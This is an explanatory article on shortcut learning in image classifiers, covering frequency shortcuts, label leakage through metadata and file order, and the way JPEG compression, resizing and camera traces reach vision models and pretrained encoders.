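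The search tries 5,500 subsets over the six stages. On the full ImageNet, it took 220 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the earlier method would need 8,500 hours, assuming its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. They timed both methods on CIFAR-10, where the search took half an hour and the earlier method took seven and a half hours.

With ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, the search's maps also allowed the network to recognise at least 60% of the images in each of six classes, compared with only two classes for the earlier maps. The rate rose from 2% to 90% for oxen and from 8% to 88% for airliners. It fell from 80% to 70% for zebras, so random sampling doesn't always find the strongest set of frequencies.

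Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 returned somewhat different sets of frequencies for the same class, but the filtered images looked similar. The filtered airplane images, for example, contained strip-like features whose orientation varied from run to run. The researchers infer that a frequency shortcut can consist of any of several sets of frequencies that produce much the same visual pattern, and any one map shows only one of these sets.

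The 2025 study considers an ImageNet class subject to a shortcut if its true positive rate on filtered images exceeds a chosen threshold. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes met this criterion at three different thresholds, with about 5% of the frequencies kept. CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolution.

| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
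| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Very strong shortcuts were therefore rare, although the researchers note that their settings may miss some. For ResNet-18, the only class above 90% was "window screen", a fine mesh. The network recognised 94% of these images after filtering but only 66% when they were whole, so the frequencies that the filter removed apparently interfered with recognition.

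### Corrupted photographs and drawings

A cue can survive some changes to an image and disappear under others. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared how networks performed on shortcut classes and on the remaining classes across several test sets. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, the networks generally did better on the shortcut classes. They also did better on these classes when the images had small alterations designed to cause errors. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures, which these changes largely left in place.

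However, the networks did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others when tested on renditions, such as cartoons, paintings and toys, which often lack the original texture. On black-and-white sketches, the networks scored about the same on both groups.

The good results under corruption are weak evidence that a shortcut helps. Networks also did better on shortcut classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs, so those classes may simply be easier. That doesn't explain the reversal on renditions, which is better evidence that the networks depend on texture. But with larger maps and low thresholds, networks did slightly better on shortcut classes in renditions too, although accuracy still fell more for those classes than for others from photographs to renditions.

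Frequency shortcuts may not always be harmful. CCT had by far the most shortcut classes, yet it classified 57.7% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50. On ordinary images, the two networks were almost equal, at 80.6% for CCT and 80.1% for ResNet-50. They also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that the shortcuts made CCT more robust.

### Whether these cues deserve the name

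Stripes are a reasonable way to recognise a zebra, and people use them too. If a shortcut is a cue unrelated to the task, the zebra map may only show that the network has learned something true about zebras. The horse test does little to settle whether the network relies on a shortcut, because a network scores lower for not labelling a horse "zebra". A person choosing among the ten labels might also prefer "ox" for a horse because horses have no stripes.

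Images with stripes but no zebra provide better evidence. In work by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, a network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. When the researchers blended the clothes with a picture of a horse, the network's confidence in "zebra" rose. This is a single example, but it shows how stripes, a reasonable cue when combined with others, become a shortcut when they are enough to override everything else in the picture.

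A picture that has lost 95% of its frequencies is also unlike anything in the training set, but the network must still give it one of the available labels. The network may tend to assign a particular label to anything unfamiliar. That label's true and false positive rates would then both be high, which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues treat as a sign of a shortcut.

The SIN-trained network may have used "Siamese cat" as such a default, since it gave that label to 98% of Siamese cats and 55% of other images. The zebra result is harder to explain this way. The network labelled 80% of zebras "zebra" but only 12% of other images, so the remaining frequencies must have carried information about zebras. By the same reasoning, the standard network's Siamese cat map was even more informative, because the network applied the label to 80% of Siamese cats and only 4% of other images, yet the researchers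 did not count it as a shortcut. Comparing these maps with random maps of the same size would help to distinguish a learned cue from a default label.

The 2025 study is more vulnerable to this problem because it judges classes by the true positive rate alone. It searches for the subset of frequencies that gives the lowest error on one class, without penalizing subsets that make every image look like that class. A few strong waves running across an image can resemble a mesh, so filtering might make almost anything look like a window screen. That would explain why the network did better on the filtered images, but the study did not test this.

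A network can use other cues even when one is sufficient to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio accept this, since CCT recognised its strongest shortcut classes better from whole images than from filtered ones. A test for sole reliance would delete the dominant frequencies and keep the rest. A collapse in accuracy would show that the network needed the deleted frequencies. If accuracy held up, the network might still use them when they were available.

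The result also depends on how few frequencies count as a "small set". When the search stopped after three stages, its maps kept about 22% of the frequencies. For ResNet-18, 993 of the 1,000 classes then passed the 10% threshold and 642 passed the 50% threshold. But the filtered pictures looked almost like the originals, apart from some artefacts, so it would not be useful to call most of these cases shortcuts.

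### Deleting frequencies and training again

Researchers can avoid the problem of strange inputs by filtering the training images as well, so that the network has already seen similar pictures. Şirin and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier on tissue, textiles and ground surfaces, where accuracy rose after they deleted the lowest frequencies. They applied the cosine transform to the whole image and grouped the resulting components by diagonal, starting with the lowest frequency in the top left corner. They trained a separate network from scratch for each number of deleted diagonals.

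On the ground surfaces, almost all of the gain came from deleting the first diagonal. Averaged over six training settings with one standard training method, ResNet-50's accuracy was 69.0% on the original images, 76.0% with the first diagonal deleted and 76.8% with four diagonals deleted. The first diagonal holds one number per colour channel, which sets the channel's average level. Networks therefore classified the surfaces better without information about the picture's overall brightness or tint.

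This is stronger evidence of a harmful cue than a dominant frequency map, because removing the cue improved the result. It also counters the objection about stripes, since a network rarely improves when it loses a fair cue. But it shows what a new network can learn without those frequencies, and is only indirect evidence of how the original network worked. To study the original network, Şirin and colleagues deleted one diagonal at a time from the test images and recorded the loss of accuracy. The lowest diagonal accounted for 28% on the ground surfaces at full resolution, and for 47% when they reduced the images to 56 by 56 pixels.

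Deleting low frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. The exceptions were two small vision transformers trained on textiles. The textile photographs show people wearing the clothes, so the background and body add many misleading low frequencies, which the researchers think transformers are more likely to use. On blurred images, the deletion helped in some cases and hurt in others, because it made the network rely more on the fine detail that blur removes. It improved accuracy by up to 8% on photographs of objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

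Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained networks. With filtered images, accuracy rose by up to 1.5% for DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, but fell sharply for CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. They conclude that CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies. But they trained only a final linear layer in these tests, so most of CLIP had not been adapted to the filtered images, which could explain some of the fall.

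Şirin and colleagues call low frequencies a shortcut only if the network depends on them disproportionately and deleting them from training and test images improves accuracy on ordinary test images. Networks trained on photographs of galaxies and satellite images of land met only the first condition. Deleting low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, but raised accuracy on altered images by up to 3% to 7%. Şirin and colleagues therefore don't count these cues as shortcuts. The cues would probably qualify under the definition from Geirhos and colleagues, which concerns failure in more demanding conditions.

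The definitions can also disagree when a cue that is sufficient for a class in the Twente group's tests is useful on nearly every image the network will process. Calling that cue a frequency shortcut means that the network can recognize the class from a small part of the spectrum. Showing that the cue does harm requires separate evidence.

### Augmentation with another class's frequencies

Deleting frequencies from every image also deletes any useful information they carry. *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the frequencies but making them less specific to one class. If networks use certain frequencies to recognise trucks, the method trains a new network on correctly labelled images of dogs, cats and ships that contain only those frequencies, so that they no longer indicate a truck.

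The method first computes a dominant frequency map for each class with an existing network. In every round of training, it selects a fixed share of the images at random and filters each one with the map of another class. For an image $x$ from class $i$ and the map $M_k$ of class $k$, the new image is

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{F}[x] \odot M_k\big], \qquad k \neq i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the result back into pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies each frequency component by its value in the map, 0 or 1. If the method draws the map of the image's own class, it leaves the image unchanged.

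Wang, Brune and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With half of the training images selected, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.4% on corrupted images and stayed at about 92% on ordinary ones. AugMix and AutoAugment alone did better on corrupted images, with 83.5% and 82.8%. Adding the new method raised these figures to 84.6% and 84.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point. The method also gave some protection against images altered to fool the network. At one moderate strength of a simple attack, accuracy rose from 54% to 61%.

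These gains don't show that the shortcuts were gone. The researchers did not compute new maps for the trained networks, and networks often become more robust when their training images are more varied. They also did not compare the maps with random masks of the same size, which could have shown whether the choice of frequencies mattered.

The maps also have weaknesses. They came from the 2022 method, whose results depend on the order in which it removes frequencies. The researchers also computed them from test images, so the final test was not fully independent of the training. If a class's frequencies are a fair cue, such as those of a zebra's stripes, the training method discourages the network from using them, as it does with harmful ones.

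### Phase, amplitude and what a network uses

The class spectra described above compare amplitudes and ignore phases. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues justified this with a 2021 study by Guangyao Chen and others, which found that convolutional networks rely on amplitude more than people do. A recent preprint reports that predictions follow phase instead, which at first seems to undermine the amplitude-based account.

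The preprint builds on an experiment from 1981, in which Oppenheim and Lim combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. People recognise the result as the image that supplied the phases. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, carried out a similar swap inside four trained networks. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a grid of numbers. In an ordinary network, each number has a size and a sign, and Yıldırım treats the sign as a simple form of phase. For images A and B from different classes, the swapped value is

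$$\tilde{h} = |h_A|\,\mathrm{sign}(h_B)$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the values that the two images produce at the same place in the network. Yıldırım put the swapped values back, let the network finish its computation, and recorded which image's class it predicted. Two of the networks allowed a fuller version of phase, because one works with complex numbers and the other applies a Fourier transform to its hidden layers.

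Across 2,488 pairs of images, predictions matched the class of the image that supplied the sign or phase more often in later layers. By the last block of layers, they did so in 91% of cases for a vision transformer, 88% for ResNet-50, and 76% and 75% for the two specialised networks. When image C replaced image B and the sizes still came from image A, most predictions switched to C's class. In the two specialised networks, swapping the Fourier phases of the original pixels made the prediction match the image that supplied the phase in only about 14% of cases.

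The result inside the network is compatible with a cue based on image amplitude. For example, a hidden unit could measure the amplitude of the stripes in an image and subtract 10. Its value would be positive for strongly striped images and negative for others, so its sign would depend on that amplitude. Swapping the sign would change the prediction, even though the classifier never used the phase of the stripes in the image.

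In ResNet-50, the effect of swapping signs depends on where the swap takes place. Each block ends by setting all negative values to zero. Swapping signs just before this step in the late blocks changed the prediction, but swapping them just after it had no effect because no negative values were left. After the step, the prediction depended on the sizes of the values instead, and replacing these sizes with an average over many images reduced accuracy almost to chance. Yıldırım acknowledges that "phase" in the study refers to several related codes rather than one quantity.

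The low figure for swapped pixels doesn't prove that networks rely more on amplitude than on phase either. A prediction that doesn't match the phase donor's class may match the amplitude donor's, or it may be a third class because the combined image looks strange.

Comparing amplitudes alone can still miss a difference between classes. In the row of eight pixels used earlier, starting with the dark pixel gave $F(4) = -160$, and starting with the bright one gave $+160$. If every cat picture contained the first pattern and every dog picture the second, the average amplitudes would be identical and ADCS would be zero at that frequency, even though a single weighted sum of the pixels would separate the two classes perfectly. Dominant frequency maps avoid this problem because they keep both the amplitude and the phase of each selected component, but for the same reason they don't show which of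 the two the network used.

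## How file metadata reaches a prediction

Most image classifiers never receive the file header, but information in it can still affect a prediction in three ways. Developers may give it to the model as an extra input. The loading software may resize or convert the image differently depending on it. Or it may record something that already altered the pixels, such as the camera or the compression setting.

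### Metadata given to the model

A well-documented case comes from KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition on detecting breast cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). The organiser, Siemens, released data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Competitors got 117 numbers describing each suspicious spot that Siemens's software had found, along with the spot's position and a patient ID, but not the images themselves. The IDs should have been useless for prediction, but they fell into four ranges with very different cancer rates. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how they won partly by using the IDs.

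| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. The winners suspected that the ranges came from different hospitals. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases.

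One task was to rank the suspicious spots so that a doctor would find as many cancer patients as possible with few false alarms. In the winners' own tests, adding the ID range raised the average share of cancer patients found from about 83% to 88%. The other task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Models without the ID usually made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it usually made theirs at around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020.

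Researchers call this leakage, meaning that collecting or preparing the data added information about the answer. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) argues that using an ID is not always wrong. If patients ended up in an ID range because they had cancer, the range can't help diagnose a new patient. But if the ranges reflect regions with different cancer rates, a model meant for those regions could fairly use them, although a direct record of the region would be better.

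The order of the files can leak the label too. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tested one part of the Chinese Mammography Database, with 1,107 breasts, about half of them cancerous. They gave a classifier only the serial number in each patient's ID. It reached an AUC (the probability of scoring a random cancer case above a random benign one) of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The dataset's label file lists long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. The fifth, sixth and seventh tenths of the serial numbers contained no cancers, and the ninth tenth contained only cancers. The researchers did not test whether anything in the images changes along with the serial number.

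Many such leaks have occurred in competitions hosted by Kaggle, a data competition company. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski et al., 2025) describes one from a competition to find simulated alien signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers processed the files in order of their labels and did not reset the timestamps, so competitors could easily predict a file's label from its timestamp. These data were not photographs, but the paper also lists image proportions and file size as sources of leaks in Kaggle competitions.

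In another Kaggle competition, the task was to identify fish in pictures from cameras on fishing boats. The notebook *Fisheries competition* prepares the image dimensions as a possible extra input because different boats probably used different cameras. In a forum thread, *Kaggle 'The Nature Conservancy Fisheries Monitoring' competition*, one participant reported a cross-entropy error of about 3 to 4 on a boat left out of training. Giving all eight categories equal probability would score 2.08, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong categories. This doesn't show that image size caused the error, because a network can also recognise a boat from the deck visible in the pictures.

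Metadata can also reach models that accept both images and text. A developer can put it in the prompt, or the model may be able to run code that reads the file's EXIF tags. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether medical images were real or AI-made. They kept each image the same and changed only a "Source" field in the accompanying text. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, recognised 97.6% of authentic chest X-rays as real when the text gave only patient details and findings. When the researchers added a source field that named an AI image editor, the figure fell to zero. Across all models and datasets, this field reduced accuracy on authentic images by 61.1% on average. The vaguer label "AI-preprocessed" had a weaker effect.

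A record of where an image came from is fair evidence about whether it is real, and the models were prompted to weigh all the information they had, so using this field is not obviously a mistake. But in some models the field completely outweighed the image, and a field like this is easy to edit.

Telling the models to ignore the field hardly helped, and accuracy was as low as 1.8% on the cases where the field had changed the answer. Chiu and colleagues propose using a second language model to flag any field that could settle the question by itself. The system then replaces that field's value with "Unknown" and asks again. If the answer changes, the system uses the model's judgement of the image alone, provided the model is highly confident in it. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gave with the field blanked out. This raised accuracy on the affected cases to as much as 99.8% for MedGemma-27B.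 The procedure can't make up for weak detection from the image, and many of the models missed most of the fakes when they saw only the image.

### Preprocessing that depends on the file

A network usually needs inputs of one fixed size. Suppose the loading software resizes a 640 by 480 pixel picture to 224 by 224. The width shrinks by a factor of 2.86 and the height by 2.14. A pattern that repeated every 20 pixels in both directions now repeats every 7 pixels horizontally and every 9.3 vertically. The picture has the same number of cycles but fewer pixels, so its spectrum, measured in cycles per pixel, stretches by 2.86 horizontally and 2.14 vertically.

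Resizing a wide picture of 640 by 480 pixels to a square makes grain that was equally fine in all directions a third finer across the picture than down it. In an upright picture of 480 by 640 pixels, the grain becomes a third finer down than across. If most cat pictures are wide and most dog pictures are upright, the grain predicts the label even though every input is square.

Squeezing can also reduce noise. Each new pixel covers about 6.1 old ones, and if the software averages them, independent noise with a spread of 10 grey levels drops to about 4. A picture that was already 224 by 224 pixels keeps the full 10. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has no detail finer than 50 cycles per image, so enlarging it to 224 by 224 leaves the range from 50 to 112 cycles empty or filled only with artefacts.

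Other ways of resizing don't solve this. Shrinking both sides by the same factor and cropping to the center preserves the proportions, but a picture of 1280 by 960 pixels still shrinks twice as much as one of 640 by 480. Padding the short side with black pixels adds bars that show the original proportions.

Software can also use header fields when it converts the pixels. A medical scanner often records thousands of brightness levels, and the DICOM header can specify which range to display. If the range is 0 to 2,000, a raw value of 500 becomes a grey level of about 64 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a range of 0 to 1,000, it becomes 128. If two scanners write different ranges into their headers, their images will differ in brightness even when the raw measurements are the same.

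Toufah and colleagues found that image size depends strongly on the label in a mammography dataset from King Abdulaziz University. The dataset sorts images by BI-RADS category, a radiologist's assessment in which 1 means nothing suspicious and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In the public copy, no image size occurs in both the normal and the suspicious group. A classifier given only the width, the height and two figures computed from them reached an average AUC of 0.98.

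They then resized every image to 224 by 224 and gave the classifier only four measures of texture and contrast. It still reached 0.85. Scaling all the images to the same short-side length beforehand made no real difference. Their untested explanation is that resizing cannot erase differences in how the two groups were previously processed, because it doesn't restore lost detail or remove the marks of earlier compression.

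Some of the 0.85 could come from real differences in breast tissue, because the researchers could not separate the effects of tissue from those of processing. The suspicious group was also small, with 126 of the 1,991 images. By contrast, in INbreast, another public mammography collection, image size predicted the assessment no better than guessing.

### How JPEG compression changes the pixels

Compression changes the pixels before any training software opens the file. JPEG follows a fixed sequence of steps to make files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss.

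1. The software converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It often halves the resolution of the colour channels, because people see colour less sharply than brightness.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It applies the cosine transform to each block. The result is 64 numbers, called coefficients, one for each wave pattern.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This is where most of the loss occurs.
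5. It packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

To display the picture, a program multiplies the stored whole numbers by the step sizes and reverses the transform. If a coefficient is 37 and the step size is 10, the software saving the file computes 3.7 and stores 4, which the display program turns back into 40. With a step size of 16, the result is 2.3, stored as 2 and turned back into 32. With a step size of 80, the stored number is 0 and the wave disappears from the block.

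A table in the file gives a step size for each of the 64 waves, usually larger for finer waves. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average level and 99 for the finest wave. The quality setting in a camera or editing program makes all the steps larger or smaller.

These steps leave several traces. At low quality, many of the finest waves are missing. The coefficients also cluster at multiples of the step. With a step of 10, many coefficients lie near 30 and 40 but hardly any near 35, and this pattern remains when a program turns the file back into pixels, apart from small rounding errors. The software also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks don't quite match at their borders, which produces a faint grid with a line every 8 pixels, or 28 cycles across an image of 224 pixels. The brightness jumps up at some borders and down at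 others, so detecting the grid requires a nonlinear rule, as did detecting the faint wave with a varying phase.

Resizing weakens the JPEG block grid but may not remove it. A picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high has 80 blocks across and 60 down. After resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, the grid still repeats 80 times across and 60 times down, both below the limit of 112 cycles that 224 pixels can represent. The grid now carries information about the picture's original size as well as its compression.

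This helps a classifier only when compression differs between the classes. That happens easily if the cat pictures come from a website that saves images with a step of 10 and the dog pictures from one that uses 16. Rounding also revealed the labels in the radio-telescope competition. The organisers had matched the averages and spreads of the simulated signals to the background, but computed the signals with 16-bit numbers and the background with 32-bit numbers. According to Sculley and colleagues, the tiny remaining differences were enough to tell the classes apart.

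### Interpolation and sharpening

Software resizes an image by calculating new pixels from the old ones, which is called interpolation. The simplest method copies the nearest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen, some with negative weights, which keeps edges sharper.

The choice of resizing method can matter a great deal for fine patterns. Suppose software shrinks the earlier row of eight pixels, with grey levels 100, 140, 100, 140 and so on, to four pixels. Keeping every second pixel gives 100, 100, 100, 100, while averaging each pair gives 120, 120, 120, 120. Both methods remove the stripes, but their results differ by 20 grey levels. When software doubles the length of a row by averaging, every second pixel has a grey level exactly halfway between those of its neighbours, which rarely happens by chance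 in a photograph.

Sharpening boosts fine detail. A common method blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original, and adds the difference back. Suppose a row of pixels crosses an edge, with values 100, 100, 100, 140, 140, 140. If the blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours, the sharpened row is 100, 100, 87, 153, 140, 140. The edge now has a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other. Sharpening this way also makes the finest stripes 2.3 times as strong, so the pixels in the row of eight now swing about 47 grey levels above and below the average instead of 20. Many phones sharpen every picture automatically, and the strength differs between phone models.

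### Colour reconstruction and lens fringing

The camera also leaves traces in the image. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, because a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters covers the sensor. The camera's software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. These estimates depend on their neighbours in a pattern that repeats with the mosaic, usually every two pixels, and the exact pattern varies with the software. Because the pattern is so fine, shrinking a large photograph to 224 by 224 pixels removes most of it.

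Lenses produce coloured fringes because glass bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which makes one colour channel slightly larger than another. If the difference is 0.1%, the channels match at the centre of the picture but are one pixel apart 1,000 pixels away. The fringe therefore gets wider towards the edges, and its direction shows which way the centre lies.

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) came across this by accident in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They wanted to train a network to recognise objects without labels. The network received two small patches from the same photograph and had to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected this to require some knowledge of objects, such as that a cat's ears are above its eyes. They had already left gaps between the patches and shifted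 them slightly at random, so that the network couldn't just follow a line from one patch to the next.

But the network could infer each patch's position in the photograph from the offset between green and magenta. It could then get the answer from the two positions without using the picture's content. To confirm this, the researchers trained a network to predict the position of a single patch, and it did surprisingly well on some images.

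They tried shifting green and magenta towards grey, and they tried randomly replacing two of the three colour channels with noise so that the network had no second channel to compare. Both remedies also remove useful colour information, such as the difference between a ripe and an unripe tomato.

The fringes were unrelated to any object class, but they became a shortcut because the network was trained to predict position, which the fringes reveal. Other traces can be useful for other tasks if the network can detect them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) shows that many widely used vision networks retain enough of these traces for a simple classifier to predict an image's compression level or camera maker.

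### What remains after deleting the header

Deleting the EXIF tags prevents anyone, including a model with access to the file, from reading the camera's name or the time of the picture there. It doesn't remove the traces in the pixels, or the image dimensions and JPEG step sizes, which a program needs to open the file. *GeoCloak* (2026), a paper on location privacy, points out that deleting a photograph's GPS tags also doesn't affect the visual evidence that multimodal models use to infer its location.

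Perlich and colleagues tested whether removing the patient ID would have fixed the KDD Cup data. They used only non-cancerous spots because the cancer rate differed between the ID ranges. A simple model using the 117 image measurements could identify spots from the lowest ID range with an AUC of 0.865 and spots from the highest with an AUC of 0.75. They concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer the ID range, and with it the cancer rate, even without the ID, so all the competition's results were probably too good. The measurements may reflect differences between the patients, such as age, as well as between machines.

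Deleting metadata can even create a cue. If a phone stores a picture sideways with a rotation tag, deleting the tag leaves the picture on its side. If this happens in only one class, the orientation predicts the label. Rosset and colleagues describe a similar failure in a competition on predicting pneumonia from hospital records. The organisers had removed the pneumonia codes, so pneumonia patients with no other conditions had empty records. The traces of this removal were enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.84.

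Saving every image again with the same JPEG setting makes the files look uniform but doesn't erase the effects of earlier compression. Suppose one website saved a picture with a quantization step of 10, which rounded a coefficient of 37 to 40. Saving it again with a step of 15 turns the 40 into 45, but if the picture had never been compressed before, the same step would have turned the 37 into 30. Both results are multiples of 15, but the coefficients will still be distributed differently in pictures that were compressed before and pictures that weren't.

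A more dependable remedy is to collect the images so that every class has the same mix of cameras, sizes and processing. The traces remain in the pixels but no longer predict the label.

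## Camera and compression traces in general-purpose vision models

Only someone who controls the training images can balance cameras and file formats across classes. Many developers instead start from an encoder, a network that another organisation has trained, often on millions or billions of web images. The encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers then build a classifier or search engine on the embeddings, usually without changing the encoder. If the embeddings contain traces of the camera or compression setting, every system built on them receives those traces too.

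Ramos and colleagues looked for such traces in 47 encoders. Eleven were supervised, trained to predict human-assigned labels for ImageNet pictures. Another 24 were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. The remaining 12 were self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions, for example by giving similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture.

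### Reading the compression setting from an embedding

A linear probe is a classifier trained on embeddings to find out what information they hold. It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The encoder stays fixed, so any information the probe uses must already be in the embedding.

Ramos and colleagues processed ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen settings and trained probes to predict which setting had been used. The six JPEG options combined three quality settings (75, 85 and 95) with full or reduced colour resolution. The other options were three strengths of sharpening, three sizes (half, original and double) and four interpolation methods. Because the settings were chosen at random, the probes could not predict them from the subject of a picture.

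Probes on some vision-language encoders identified the compression, sharpening and resizing correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to recover, though probes on the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The traces were clearest in a vision-language version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They were also clear in supervised versions of ConvNeXt, while self-supervised encoders generally had the weakest traces.

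### Naming the camera from the edge of a picture

Testing for camera traces is harder because researchers can't randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph. Ramos and colleagues built a dataset called FlickrExif from 356,459 photographs taken between 2000 and 2024, all with EXIF tags and collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They accepted at most ten pictures a month from each photographer, and no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets.

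The subject of a photograph can reveal the camera settings. Ramos and colleagues note that night photographs often need a high light sensitivity (ISO), so a probe could predict the ISO value just by distinguishing night from day. They therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising objects. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, this leaves a frame less than three pixels wide.

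The probes still identified the camera's maker more often than the 11% expected from guessing among nine makers. Their accuracy was above 20% for every vision-language encoder and above 30% for some. It did not exceed 30% for any self-supervised encoder, and it was below 20% for some supervised ones. Accuracy rose when the researchers covered less of the picture, which suggests that people photograph different things with different cameras.

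These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the conference version, Ramos and colleagues covered 90% of each picture before the encoder's software cropped it. The software varies between encoders, but cropping removes the outer edge, the only part left uncovered. For example, if the software shrinks a wide picture to 256 pixels high, the cover leaves strips of about 7 pixels each at the top and bottom. Cutting out the central 224 by 224 pixels then removes 16 pixels from each of those edges, so the encoder receives only the cover.

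This may be why self-supervised encoders scored close to chance in the conference version. In the corrected version, which crops all pictures to the same size before covering them, self-supervised encoders get some of the best scores and the gaps between the three groups are smaller. Vision-language encoders still lead on most attributes.

### When compression matches or opposes the label

To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a test image's embedding with those of all the training images and takes the label from the most similar ones (ten for ImageNet). They varied which training images had the same processing as the test image across five set-ups.

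The table lists them for compression. Its last two columns use an invented example. In it, the test image has a similarity of 0.60 to a training image of the right class and 0.55 to one of a wrong class, and having the same compression as the test image adds 0.08 to a training image's similarity.

| Set-up | Right-class images | Other images | Similarity, right class | Similarity, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
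| All-same | Same compression as test image | Same | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All-diff | Different | Different | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pos-same | Same | Different | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Neg-same | Different | Same | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Uniform | Random | Random | 0.60 or 0.68 | 0.55 or 0.63 |

The wrong class ranks first only in the neg-same set-up. In all-diff, the mismatch lowers every similarity equally, so the order stays the same. In uniform, the closest images are those of the right class that happen to have the same compression.

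In the experiments, accuracy depended heavily on whether the right-class images or the others had been processed in the same way as the test image, especially for vision-language encoders. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation had little effect. Ramos and colleagues give an example using one picture and one of the most affected encoders. Four of the picture's ten nearest neighbours were of the right class when all the images shared its processing (all-same), eight when only the right-class images did (pos-same) and two when only the others did (neg-same). An ordinary network is much less sensitive. When Stojnić and colleagues later trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its accuracy differed between pos-same and neg-same by 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing.

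Accuracy was typically only slightly lower in all-diff and uniform than in all-same. The usual robustness test, which alters every test image in the same way, resembles all-diff, so it would miss most of the effect. But pos-same and neg-same are artificial, because they need a separate training set for every test image. Ramos and colleagues call them extreme cases that could still occur for a particular image, and regard uniform as more realistic.

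PairCams, a set of 730 pairs of photographs taken for the study, tests the effect of cameras on encoders. Each pair shows the same scene from the same angle, once through a smartphone and once through an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, the task was to find its partner by picking the most similar embedding from a collection. Some encoders were almost always right when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the partner, but the success rate of one of them fell below 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. All the encoders did worse in the second case, and vision-language encoders had the largest drop.

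This test needs no artificial processing, and real photo collections mix phones with older cameras. However, most of the phones date from 2018 or later and all the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so their pictures may differ visibly in contrast and colour as well as in faint traces. The test can't separate the effects of the visible differences from those of the traces.

### How closely compression follows the label

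Ramos and colleagues could not explain why encoders pick up these traces. In a follow-up from August 2026, Stojnić and colleagues argue that the cause is shortcut learning. Pictures of some subjects tend to come from similar cameras and websites, so the traces help to predict the label or caption during training.

To measure this association in ImageNet, they used Cramér's V, a number between 0 (no association) and 1 (a perfect one). It starts from a table that counts the images for every combination of class and compression setting. If $O$ is the count in a cell and $E$ is the count expected if class and setting were unrelated, then

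$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)} \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and the table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns. In the first section's example, an app had sharpened 480 of 500 cat pictures and 20 of 500 dog pictures. The expected count is 250 in all four cells, the sum is 846, and $V$ is 0.92.

Stojnić and colleagues found a $V$ of 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version, and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 22,000 classes. In the cat and dog example, a $V$ of about 0.047 would mean the app had sharpened 262 cat photos and 238 dog photos. A rule based on sharpening would then be right 52% of the time. $V$ can be low over 1,000 classes even when a few of them have a strong association.

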